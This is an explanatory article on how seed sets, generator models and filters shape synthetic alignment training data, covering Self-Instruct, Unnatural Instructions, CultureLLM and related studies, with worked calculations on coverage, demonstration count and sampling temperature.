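# How seed examples shape model-generated alignment training data

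## How a few examples become a training set

Developers use alignment training data to teach language models to follow instructions, keep to certain values, and prefer some answers over others. Language models now write much of this data. Developers write or collect a small number of seed examples, called the seed set, and have a model, called the generator, produce thousands more examples from them. This step is called expansion. Seed examples are unrelated to the random seed that fixes a program's random numbers.

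An entire dataset can be generated from a seed set of a few dozen or a few hundred items, so the seed set's gaps and quirks may appear throughout the generated data. Sometimes they don't, because the generator and the rule for selecting its outputs have strong tendencies of their own.

### What the data consist of

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. It can then continue almost any passage but follows instructions poorly. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, usually responded to instructions with irrelevant and repetitive text and failed to stop. Alignment training comes after pretraining and draws on a few kinds of material.

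The simplest kind of training example is an instruction with an answer, such as a request to convert 85°F to Celsius followed by the conversion. Developers use such pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the reference answer y more probable given the instruction x. Formally, it minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y given x. Jiang (2025) points out in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* that the weakness of this learning by imitation is that the model trains only on good answers and gets no explicit signal about bad ones.

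Preference pairs supply that signal. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only the pairs and does without a reward model, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains. DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of its earlier self, π_ref, and computes a margin:

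Δ = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

y_w is the better answer and y_l the worse one. The margin Δ is positive when training has multiplied the better answer's probability by a larger factor than the worse answer's. The procedure minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β controls how far the model can move from its frozen copy.

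Other examples are value-laden prompts, questions whose answers reveal a model's values or character. If someone asks where to buy steroids, for instance, a model can refuse curtly, gently, or with a lecture. These prompts need answers before they can be used for training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used theirs to make preference pairs. The preferred answer in each pair came from a model that had been given a written description of the desired character. The rejected answer came from the model they were about to train, which answered the same prompt without the description.

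### Why models write it

The obvious reason to have a model write the examples is price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one human-labelled preference example at about $1.30, compared with about one cent for a model-made example for general helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. They trained three open models, each with seven to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on equal dollar amounts of human and synthetic data. At every budget where they trained on both, up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data. Human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and then only for helpfulness and on two of the three models. A language model scored the results, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

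The gains from synthetic data also levelled off within a few hundred dollars of spending. Banerjee and colleagues suspect the quality of the data, since a single small generator wrote every example and a single model labelled them all. A developer who reaches that point gains little by buying more of the same data and has to change how the data are made.

Scarcity also matters, because expert labels are hard to obtain at scale and human feedback may stop being informative once a model performs as well as the people rating it (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the use of synthetic instruction data is still growing, and that this makes it harder to say where a dataset came from.

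### Self-Instruct, step by step

Most later pipelines descend from the one that Wang and colleagues built in 2022, in which GPT-3 wrote the data for its own fine-tuning.

Self-Instruct began with 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote without consulting existing datasets. Each task had an instruction and one worked instance (an input, where the task needed one, and an output). Twenty-five were classification tasks, whose answers come from a short fixed list, such as "promotion" or "not promotion" for an email.

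To get new instructions, the pipeline drew eight existing ones and listed them by number under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks". The list ended at "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continued it with up to seven new tasks. Examples placed in a prompt to show a model what is wanted are called demonstrations, and they steer its output without training it. Six of the eight demonstrations always came from the human-written tasks, and the other two came from tasks GPT-3 had produced earlier, added for variety. Human-written examples included in every round's prompt, like those six, form a human anchor.

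GPT-3 next sorted the new instructions into classification tasks and other tasks, using 31 labelled seed tasks in its prompt as examples. For the other tasks, it wrote an input first and then the answer. With classification tasks, this order tended to produce inputs that all had the same label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences. So for classification tasks, it listed the possible labels first and then wrote an input to fit each one.

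The last step was filtering. A filter is any rule or model that decides which generated items to keep. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already in it was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, relative to their length. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the river" share five words out of six, which gives 0.83, so the later one is dropped. If the second instruction said "a river" instead, the score would be 0.67 and both would be kept. Because the rule compares only wording, it can miss instructions that repeat the same meaning in different words. The pipeline also removed instructions containing words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", because a text-only model usually cannot handle them. It dropped duplicate instances, instances that gave different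 outputs for the same input, instructions that were too long or too short, and outputs that repeated the input.

Surviving instructions went back into the pool and could serve as demonstrations later. The process cost about $600 and ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, or roughly 300 instructions for every seed task.

One author checked the quality of 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three were right in 54%. That last figure has a sampling error of about seven points either way and rests on one person's judgement, but nearly half the dataset appears to have had at least one fault.

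Training on the generated data improved GPT-3 despite the errors. On a benchmark of 119 unfamiliar tasks, scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with reference answers, GPT-3's score rose from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8. The authors suggest that the faulty items still helped because most were partly correct or in the right format, which is useful to a model that hasn't yet learned how to answer an instruction. The errors did reduce performance, however. A model trained on the same instructions and inputs, but with outputs rewritten by a later InstructGPT model, did 10% better in human evaluation.

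The recipe remains in use. *REFINE-AF* (Roy, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reused the 175 seed tasks, the six-and-two prompt and the 0.7 threshold, but replaced GPT-3 with three small open models. A Slovene project, *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), kept the ROUGE-L filter but replaced the written tasks with topics and source documents. Often, the model that generates the data is no longer the one being trained. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) was trained on instructions generated by a larger model, GPT-3.5, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents Self-Instruct as a way to train a weaker model on a stronger model's output. It also warns that synthetic data tend to lack diversity and inherit errors even when humans write the seeds.

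### Seeds, generator and filter

Pipelines of this type differ in many details, but one expression covers what they have in common:

q(x) ∝ A(x) · Σ_S w(S) · p(x | S)

Here x is any item the dataset might contain, and q(x) is its share of the finished dataset. S is a set of demonstrations that appear together in one prompt, and w(S) is how often the pipeline uses that set. p(x | S) is the probability that the generator writes x when S is in its prompt, and Σ_S adds up the contributions from all the sets the pipeline might draw. A(x) is the chance that the filter keeps x. Many filters keep an item only if its quality score reaches a threshold, as Jiang writes it, so A(x) is either 1 or 0. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Because filtering removes items, the remaining shares have to be divided by their total to add up to one.

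Each Self-Instruct prompt includes six of the 175 seed tasks, so a given task appears on average in about one prompt in 29. About 37 billion different groups of six are possible. A developer can alter w without writing new seeds by drawing some tasks more often than others.

An invented example shows how the seeds, the generator and the filter interact. Suppose each prompt holds one demonstration. A fifth of the demonstrations are coding tasks, and the rest are writing tasks. The generator writes a coding task 60% of the time after a coding demonstration and 5% of the time after a writing demonstration. Coding tasks then make up 16% of the raw output (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05). Suppose the overlap filter discards half of the coding tasks, because their wording is so similar, and a tenth of the writing tasks. Coding ends up at just under 10% of the dataset, about half its share of the seeds,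 without anyone intending it. The table varies one of these assumptions at a time.

| Change to the pipeline | Part affected | Coding share of the kept data |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| Coding demonstrations doubled, from 20% to 40% | w | 17% |
| Generator follows a coding demonstration 90% of the time | p | 14% |
| Filter discards both kinds at the same rate | A | 16% |

An inherited bias is a skew in generated data that comes from the seeds, the generator or the filter, and Self-Instruct has an example of each. For the seeds, Wang and colleagues observe that coding tasks in the prompt make new coding tasks more likely. In the error-detection task, the generator produced the run of grammatical sentences even though nothing in the instruction required them. The filter's ban on the word "graph", meant to exclude requests about pictures, would also remove every request to explain graph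 theory.

Roy and colleagues nearly isolated the generator's effect by keeping the seeds and filtering rules fixed and changing the model. They counted distinct combinations of main verb and object ("write essay", "classify tweet") in 15,000 instructions from each model. Two versions of Meta's Llama 2 produced 828 and 790 combinations, while Mistral 7B produced 467. They apparently ran each model once, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the seeds.

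Multiplication affects rare material more severely. A kind of item will be missing from the dataset if the filter never passes it, or if no prompt in use gives the generator a realistic chance of writing it, and strength elsewhere cannot make up for this. Each wanted kind that is missing lowers the dataset's coverage, which is the share of wanted kinds it contains at all.

The expression describes one point in the process, but two of its terms change when a pipeline reuses its own output. Self-Instruct draws two of its eight demonstrations from earlier output, so w changes as the pool fills. The overlap rule compares each candidate with everything kept so far, so A(x) decreases as the pool gains examples similar to x. Self-Instruct also generates instructions and instances with separate prompts and different demonstrations, so a skew can enter at either stage.

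### What can serve as a seed

The tasks in Self-Instruct are worked examples, and some writers use "seed" only for such examples. Yang and colleagues use "seed expansion" for growing a corpus from a small set of examples or instructions, and put generation from topics or documents in other categories. *DS²-Instruct* (2026) likewise separates expanding human-written seeds from converting web documents. A wider sense is more useful for tracing where a property of the data came from. Anything that people select and give the generator can take the place of S, though these inputs differ in how much of the output they determine.

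Worked examples set the subject, format, length, and tone, and show what counts as a good answer. They can prompt the generator to produce new kinds of task, as in Self-Instruct, or close variants of the examples, which is lookalike expansion. Jiang notes that methods of this type often inherit the limited variety of their first examples.

The opening words of a text can also be a seed, with the generator writing the rest. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of bias in models trained on synthetic data, produced artificial biographies partly by having a generator continue the beginnings of real ones. It chose the length of the opening and the randomness of the sampling to balance likeness to human writing against variety of vocabulary. At the extreme, *Magpie* (2024) gives its generator, a model that has already had alignment training, only the marker that opens a user's turn,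 and the generator fills in a plausible user request. Every prompt is then identical, so the sum over S shrinks to a single term, and the mix of topics depends only on the generator and the filter.

When the seeds are whole documents, much of the content comes from human text. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns real users' queries into reusable templates and matches them with documents, so the answers consist mostly of human-written text. *Mimir* (2026), a small language model, relied partly on the same idea because permissibly licensed Danish instruction data were scarce. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, generated candidate examples and then audited each one in a separate call. Because the same model serves as both p and A, it may overlook the kinds of errors it tends to make.

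Topics and personas determine much less of the generated text. Banerjee and colleagues gave their generator a randomly drawn description of a person and had it write that person's opening message, purely to increase variety. The Romanian project *Neurograf v1* (2026) starts from short topic seeds and expands them twice, adding context and narrative detail the second time, to produce a passage to ask questions about. The seed sets the passage's subject, but the generator supplies nearly all of the wording and detail. A small model filters out unsuitable material during this process, and the developers accepted some mistakes from it in exchange for speed. Where such a filter screens seeds before expansion, it acts through w, and an error affects everything that would have been generated from that seed.

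Written principles are the most abstract kind of seed. Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten first-person statements for each character, including one about using gentle teasing to keep a conversation friendly. They also wrote several prompts by hand for each statement, which a model expanded into a longer and more varied list, so their pipeline uses both principles and worked examples. Anthropic uses a much longer document, a constitution that sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. Claude uses it to generate conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions. Such principles don't specify who is asking, how they phrase the request, or what the situation is. The generator has to invent these details, and even a well-written principle can still yield a narrow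 set of scenes.

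## Choosing the seeds: which properties carry over

Researchers can find out what a seed set contributes by changing the seeds while keeping the generator, filter and dataset size the same. Most experiments of this kind use general instructions, mathematics or code, because automatic tests can score the trained models. Experiments on safety and value data are newer and less complete.

### Five sets of three demonstrations

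*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich et al., 2022) built a dataset from only 15 demonstrations, taken from Super-Natural Instructions, a large human-written collection of language tasks. It divided them into five sets of three. Each prompt showed one set followed by the heading for a fourth example, which OpenAI's text-davinci-002 then wrote. Every demonstration had an instruction, an input and a "Constraints" field, which limited the form of the answer (for instance, to "True" or "False") or read "None" if the task had no such limit. The model wrote the answers in a separate step.

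Honovich and colleagues tested how much the choice of demonstrations mattered by generating 2,000 items from each set and training an 11-billion-parameter model on each batch. They scored the models on other Super-Natural Instructions tasks by word overlap with reference answers, and averaged the scores over three training runs.

| Demonstration set | Demonstrations without a constraint | Trained model's score |
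|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 3 | 46.9 |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 46.1 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 41.9 |
| 5 | 1 of 3 | 46.0 |
| 400 items from each set | 5 of 15 | 46.1 |

Four of the sets gave nearly the same result, but set 4 did clearly worse. Looking for a reason, Honovich and colleagues noticed that 1,376 of the 2,000 items generated from set 4 (69%) had no constraints. This is very close to the 67% of demonstrations without any.

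The other sets don't follow the same pattern. Their counts of unconstrained items ranged from 28 to 880, or from 1.4% to 44%. If the generator had copied the proportions in its prompt, sets 1, 3 and 5 would each have produced about 667 such items, and set 2 none. The paper doesn't report which set produced which count, but 44% is at least 11 percentage points above the proportional share for any of them. The count of 28 would be close to proportional if it came from set 2. If it came from one of the others, the generator almost entirely dropped a feature that a third of its demonstrations had. A developer therefore can't predict how common a property will be in the generated data just by counting the seeds that have it.

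Missing constraints could plausibly explain the low score, because the generator used the constraints field when it wrote the answers. In a separate test, the score fell from 46.9 to 43.9 when Honovich and colleagues hid the constraints during answer writing, and to 41.7, almost the same as set 4's score, when they removed the field from the whole process. But they found this explanation after seeing the bad result, and the sets differ in other ways too. Set 4, for example, includes an arithmetic problem and a long passage about property tax. Five sets are also too few to estimate how often a developer would end up with a bad one.

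The equal mix scored slightly above the five sets' average of 45.5, even though a fifth of its items came from set 4. Rotating several small sets of demonstrations takes almost no extra effort and limits the damage from a poor one, which is useful because set 4 has no obvious flaws in advance.

### Format carries over more than subject

The 15 demonstrations produced a wide range of subjects. In a sample of 200 generated items, Honovich and colleagues counted 117 distinct kinds of task, 85 of which appeared only once. The inputs were also less alike than those in Super-Natural Instructions itself. But all the demonstrations came from one collection and had the same formal layout, which the generated items kept.

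To loosen the format, the researchers had a model rewrite each instruction in two freer ways, leaving the input and the answer unchanged. For example, a formal instruction to classify a recipe as sweet or savoury became a direct question with the recipe in the middle of the sentence. This expanded the dataset from 68,478 items to 240,670. Training on the larger version raised the score from 42.0 to 50.7 on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities, and from 16.0 to 28.1 on BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks. But when the BIG-bench tasks were in a question-and-answer format, the two versions scored almost the same (29.5 and 29.4).

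Honovich and colleagues suspect that models trained on the original version came to rely on its exact format. The extra data could account for some of the gain, but on LMentry the paraphrases helped even when the datasets were the same size. On Super-Natural Instructions, where the seeds came from, paraphrasing lowered the score from 51.9 to 49.3. A developer who tests only on prompts that look like the seeds would conclude that the paraphrases did harm, and wouldn't notice that the model trained without them depended on one layout.

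### How many seeds are enough

Wang and colleagues wrote that more diverse seed tasks lead to more diverse and better generated tasks, but they didn't test this. Some later work assumes the link holds. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), a study of how variety affects fine-tuning, changes the number of seed topics to produce datasets with more or less variety.

The number of seeds is easier to test than their diversity. Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, used sets of 100, 1,000 and all available seed questions (between 3,000 and 7,500) in school mathematics, database queries and school science. From each set, a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, produced up to 100,000 training items in one of three ways. It wrote new answers to the seed questions, rephrased the questions and answered them, or wrote and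 answered new questions modelled on the seeds. Chan and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Llama 2 7B, on the results. The table gives its percentage accuracy after training on 100,000 items.

| Subject | What the generator wrote | 100 seeds | 1,000 seeds | All seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | New answers | 32.1 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| Mathematics | Rephrased questions | 41.7 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
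| Mathematics | New questions | 53.5 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Database queries | New answers | 40.7 | 63.0 | 72.3 |
| Database queries | Rephrased questions | 52.4 | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| Database queries | New questions | 71.2 | 72.5 | 74.1 |
| Science | New answers | 60.8 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| Science | Rephrased questions | 61.9 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| Science | New questions | 73.1 | 77.3 | 78.3 |

More seeds helped in every case, but the size of the gain depended on how the generator used them. For database queries, using 100 seeds instead of 7,000 lowered the score by 32 points when the generator wrote new answers and by 3 points when it wrote new questions. The drop for rephrasing, a form of lookalike expansion, was in between. Writing new questions can make up for a small seed set because the generator supplies variety, but only a capable generator can do this. When Chan and colleagues had the weak Llama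 2 7B write the new mathematics questions, accuracy fell by about 15%. The same change lowered accuracy only slightly for rephrasing.

A small seed set can also be expanded too far. When the only expansion was new answers to the same 100 database questions, accuracy reached 49.3% at 10,000 items and then dropped to 40.7% at 100,000.

Chan and colleagues fitted a curve to these results in which the benefit of expansion depends on the factor

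1 − e^(−(Q/S)/R*)

Q is the number of generated items, S is the number of seeds, and R* is a constant estimated from the results. The factor approaches 1 as the number of items per seed grows, and reaches 0.63 when Q/S equals R*. For mathematics, R* was about 27 for new answers, 79 for rephrased questions and 386 for new questions. By this estimate, a seed can support roughly 14 times as many new questions as new answers before returns diminish to the same degree. The order differed for science, where rephrasing had the lowest value, at 11. The curve also overstates the benefit of generating many items per seed. Before fitting it, Chan and colleagues replaced each score with the best one achieved on the same or a smaller budget, so the curve can flatten but can't show a decline like the one for database queries.

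*OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger comparison with programming tasks, generating 2.5 million items from each of three seed sets. A small set contained algorithmic problems from the LeetCode practice site, and a larger one contained 25,443 algorithmic problems from ten sites. The third contained 1.43 million generic coding instructions, which a model had written using Python functions from GitHub as inspiration. The benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of short programming problems, and their "plus" versions check each solution with more tests.

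| Model trained | Seeds | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Algorithmic, small | 69.5 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Algorithmic, large | 71.3 | 69.5 | 74.1 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generic, large | 71.7 | 70.3 | 74.0 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Algorithmic, small | 81.7 | 76.8 | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Algorithmic, large | 84.8 | 79.3 | 83.1 | 72.2 |
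| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Generic, large | 85.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 71.7 |

The larger algorithmic set raised the two HumanEval scores by 1.8 to 3.6 points. MBPP hardly changed, and MBPP+ rose by about a point. Ahmad and colleagues call the gains substantial, which seems overstated. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Qwen's 3.1-point gain means it solved five more. The larger set also drew on ten sites instead of one, so the variety of sources may have mattered as much as the number of examples.

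Switching from algorithmic to generic seeds made even less difference, although the generic set was 56 times as large. The only sizeable change was a 2.7-point loss for Llama on MBPP+. Ahmad and colleagues recommend combining both kinds because their full dataset did better than either part. But the full dataset had 5 million items, twice as many as each part, and they also found that scores rise with dataset size, which may explain the gain.

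Code is at best a proxy for alignment data. A programming benchmark measures whether a solution runs correctly, so it wouldn't detect a tone, a moral stance or an assumption about the user that carried over from the seeds into the generated tasks.

Seeds matter least when the content comes from another source. *DataEvolver* (2026) describes a system that converts existing raw datasets into training data, using 20 seed examples only to show what a finished item should look like. Cutting the 20 seeds to five lowered the score by less than three points on each of seven benchmarks. Three different sets of 20 gave almost the same results. With seeds from school mathematics, the trained model scored 66.8 on competition problems, compared with 67.7 when the seeds were competition problems. This stability doesn't extend to pipelines like Self-Instruct, where the generator has no source of content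 besides the seeds.

### What a random draw leaves out

Average benchmark scores can hide the loss of uncommon items. Here a simple calculation is more useful. Suppose developers draw n seeds at random from all the requests they want a model to handle, and a share p of those requests are of one kind, such as questions from people caring for a parent with dementia. Each draw misses that kind with probability 1 − p, so the whole seed set misses it with probability

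(1 − p)^n

If 175 seeds, the number in Self-Instruct, are drawn at random from user requests, the chance that they include no example of a kind that makes up 1% of requests is 0.99^175, or 17%. For a kind that makes up 0.1%, the chance is 84%. To reduce it to 5%, developers need about 3/p seeds, where p is the kind's share of requests. That is roughly 300 seeds for a 1% kind and 3,000 for a 0.1% kind.

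The risks add up when there are many uncommon kinds of request. If twenty kinds each make up 1% of requests, a random set of 175 seeds misses three or four of them on average, and has only about a 2% chance of including all twenty. Even one example of a kind may not be enough, because that seed, with whatever is odd about it, then has to represent the whole kind. A 1% kind has a 48% chance of appearing at most once.

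Few seed sets are random draws. Wang and colleagues and their labmates wrote theirs, and people who work together probably overlook many of the same things. The risk of missing kinds of request outside the writers' experience is therefore likely to be higher than the formula gives. Developers can avoid relying on chance by listing the kinds they want and writing several seeds for each. This doesn't help with kinds that nobody thought to list. Looking for those, for example using a model's internal features, is part of auditing.

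A kind of example that is missing from the seeds can still appear in the generated data, because the generator also draws on what it learned in training. Without seeds to guide it, though, a generator tends to produce what is common. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) built sentences from groups of everyday concepts. When a model generated the groups without seeds, it used frequent, generic terms and covered only 805 different concepts. Starting each group from two seed concepts gave better coverage.

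Which seeds appear together also matters. *LinkQA* (2025), a method for generating questions and answers, compared prompts with one, two and three seeds and found more variety with more seeds. When the seeds were chosen at random, each generated question tended to stay close to just one of them. When the seeds shared a piece of knowledge, the questions drew on them more evenly. Overall variety was similar in both cases, so measuring variety alone wouldn't show whether the generator had combined its seeds or used only one.

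### Selecting rare and difficult seeds

Developers with a large pool of existing instructions can select seeds instead of writing them. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, did this for the Infinity Instruct Subject dataset. They collected about 7 million instructions from public datasets and had a language model tag each one with the skills and knowledge it required. They then merged tags with similar meanings and dropped infrequent ones, which left 21,378.

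They then used four rules to choose about 1.2 million seeds. Three of the rules concern difficulty, and two of those use the loss, which is high when the model assigns the reference answer a low probability.

- **Rare skills.** They kept every instruction with at least one tag that occurred fewer than 200 times, and a random 30% of those with a tag that occurred 200 to 500 times.
- **Several skills at once.** They kept instructions with more than four tags.
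- **High loss.** They took 200,000 instructions on which the loss of Llama 2 7B was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average.
- **Little improvement.** They took the 50,000 instructions on which the loss fell least after fine-tuning on a sample balanced across subjects.

Both approaches have weaknesses. Du and colleagues had already discarded tags with fewer than 100 occurrences as noise, so the rarity rule probably missed the rarest skills. A difficult instruction can produce a high loss, but so can a garbled or wrong answer. Selecting for difficulty may therefore also pick up errors, which the generator would then build on. The pipeline uses a model to judge the quality of new instructions, but only after expanding the seeds.

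Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a sample of the selected seeds and, for comparison, on a random sample from the whole pool. The model trained on selected seeds scored 6.4 on AlpacaEval and 3.9 on Arena-Hard, compared with 4.5 and 3.5 for the model trained on the random sample. In both benchmarks, a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4. The gains are small and at the bottom of the scale. Both models were also trained on the seeds directly, so the results don't show that data expanded from the selected seeds would be better than data expanded from random ones. A second experiment compared sets of 20,000 generated instructions and found that wider coverage and greater difficulty were both associated with better models. This supports the aim of the four rules but doesn't test the rules themselves.

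*S³-R1* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. It generated training questions for a model that searches for information before answering, once from difficult seed questions and once from random, easier ones. With the random seeds, training became unstable after about 300 steps and the model improved less. A safety study, *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), also favours difficult seeds over plain harmful requests. Its difficult seeds are prompts that had already got past a model's safeguards.

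### Seeds for value data

In value data, principles do not specify a situation, and *C-VARC* (2025), a corpus of Chinese value rules, offers a way to measure this problem. The project generated 5,000 training examples from the names of values alone and another 5,000 from concrete rules of conduct. Questions generated from rules were less similar to their nearest neighbours in the dataset, and their wording was more varied for all 50 values. Models trained on them were also better aligned by the project's measures. *C-VARC* does not attribute this improvement to the variety, and rightly so, because a rule also contains more information about what a value requires than its name does.

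Comparisons between different sets of hand-written value seeds are harder to find. Maiya and colleagues report that adding their trait-specific prompts made training much more efficient, but they were comparing training with and without those prompts. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses no seed examples. The generator brainstorms 100 domains for each value from a written description, so it chooses the situations itself.

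In some pipelines, the seeds' stance carries over completely by design. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) selected 50 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, to train models that reflect the views of nine cultures. They chose the questions by hand to cover as many topics as possible, and the final set covers seven, including religion, migration and security. They also wanted questions that a language model could answer clearly, which may have excluded some of the more ambiguous moral issues.

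GPT-4 rephrased each question and replaced some words with synonyms, giving about ten variants per question. A filter kept only the variants that scored as close in meaning to the original. Every variant kept the original question's answer. For Arabic culture, for instance, Li and colleagues produced that answer by averaging survey responses from Jordan and Iraq. If the average misrepresents other Arabic speakers, every variant repeats the mistake, and the filter can't catch it because it checks only the questions.

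The questions can also change meaning when they are reworded. In one survey item, respondents say whether a main goal in life has been to make their parents proud. Li and colleagues present several variants as equivalent, including one about bringing "vanity" to one's parents. Their study with 50 human raters supported the method overall, but this variant means something different from the original. The training data still pair it with the original answer, so the model learns a culture's supposed opinion on a statement that no respondent was asked about.

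## Setting up the expansion: how strongly the generator follows the seeds

After choosing a seed set, a developer must decide how closely the generated items should follow it. CultureLLM generated variants that kept each survey question's answer and most of its meaning, while Self-Instruct used its seeds to generate new tasks. Running either project's seeds through the other's pipeline could have produced a very different dataset. Most of the settings that control how closely items follow the seeds act on p(x | S), the probability that the generator writes item x when its prompt contains demonstrations S.

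### One demonstration or several

A single example doesn't show which of its features matter. Given only "can you help me improve my spanish", a generator can't infer whether the developer wants requests about Spanish, about languages, or about learning in general. A paraphrase fits all three, so the generator will probably produce paraphrases.

Lee, Guu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Neural Data Augmentation via Example Extrapolation*, the year before Self-Instruct. They trained a language model, T5, to read K examples from one category and write another. They hid the category's name, so the model had to work from the examples. The data were short requests to a digital assistant in 150 categories, and the generated items were added to categories with few real examples. With K = 1, a classifier trained on the expanded data did no better on those rare categories than one trained without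 the generated items. Showing two examples at a time improved the results, and showing more improved them further. The pool of real examples was the same throughout, so the gain came from showing several together. At K = 10, the score on rare categories reached 80.4 out of 100, compared with 64.5 when Lee and colleagues duplicated the real examples instead.

More varied demonstrations also produced more varied requests. The model wrote requests about Spanish, Japanese and Italian when all five demonstrations asked for help with languages. When some of the five concerned mathematics, physics and programming, it wrote requests about history, the C programming language and counting.

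A small calculation shows why a few more demonstrations help so much. Suppose half of all suitable items have some incidental feature, such as being phrased as a question. The probability that K randomly drawn demonstrations all agree on it, and so make it look like a requirement, is

2 × (1/2)^K

If half the seeds have a given feature, the chance that all the demonstrations in a prompt agree on it is 100% for one demonstration, 50% for two, 25% for three and 6% for five. With ten independent features of this kind, three demonstrations would make two or three of them look compulsory on average. This calculation assumes that the seeds vary. All 15 demonstrations in Unnatural Instructions had the same layout, so showing more of them at once couldn't have revealed that the layout was optional.

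More demonstrations don't always help. *ProGen* (2022), which generated data for training small classifiers, found consistent gains with up to eight demonstrations, but adding more sometimes didn't help. That limit may not hold for current models, which handle much longer prompts.

The order of demonstrations also matters, at least when models answer questions. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations and found that the last position had about 2% more influence than the first. *SMMILE* (2025), a test on medical images and questions, found a far larger effect: accuracy rose by up to 71 percentage points when the last demonstration had the same answer as the question. Neither paper tested how order affects the writing of new data, but shuffling the demonstrations is easy and prevents the same seed from always coming last.

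Developers can also draw a fresh set of demonstrations for each prompt, as Self-Instruct did, so that features common to one set don't spread through the whole dataset. How they choose each set may matter less than having demonstrations at all. *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) generated clinical notes with demonstrations chosen for variety, with random ones, and with none. Readers struggled to tell the first two kinds from real notes but recognised more than 90% of the notes generated without demonstrations.

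### Temperature

Generators choose each word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list. The temperature T controls how even the weights are. If the model gives candidate i a score z_i, the probability of choosing it is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two possible next words have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature T = 1, the less likely word's probability falls to about 1% at T = 0.5 and rises to 25% at T = 2. A higher temperature therefore lets the generator move further from its most typical output, but it applies to every word, including those where the unlikely alternative is a mistake.

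*SynAE* (2026), which evaluates synthetic test data for tool-using agents, found that at higher temperatures the generated data covered more of the real data, but fewer generated items resembled a real one. Raising a Mistral model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the effective number of distinct items it generated from 4.7 to 7.5.

Raising the sampling temperature seems to improve training only slightly. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) found that temperature had a moderate effect on variety but little on the trained model's accuracy, which depended much more on the number of items. *BARE* (2025), a study of generation from very few seeds, tried temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 and found only small gains. One explanation, from *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), is that temperature changes the choice of words but not of concepts. That claim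 is too strong, since the opening words of an item often determine its subject, but it fits the modest results.

### What the prompt asks for

Expansion prompts usually specify which features of the seeds to keep. The prompt in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) requests new instructions that match the demonstrations in style and difficulty without duplicating them. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) adds a sentence telling the generator to imitate the example but not "simply modify or rewrite" it. In *Synthetic Data RL* (2025), the demonstrations supply the format and a separate passage supplies the subject knowledge, much as in *DataEvolver*. The generator may not follow these instructions, so the developer has to check its output.

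A developer can also reward departure from existing items. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) requests candidates unlike the existing set E, then scores each candidate c by how much it adds to the set's diversity:

D(c; E) = D̃(E ∪ {c}) − D̃(E)

D̃ can be any measure of a whole set's diversity. The scores inform the instructions for the next round of candidates. The time needed to compute each score grows at least in proportion to the number of items already in the set, which was manageable for about 2,000 items. A dataset of 100,000 would take roughly 2,500 times as much computation to score.

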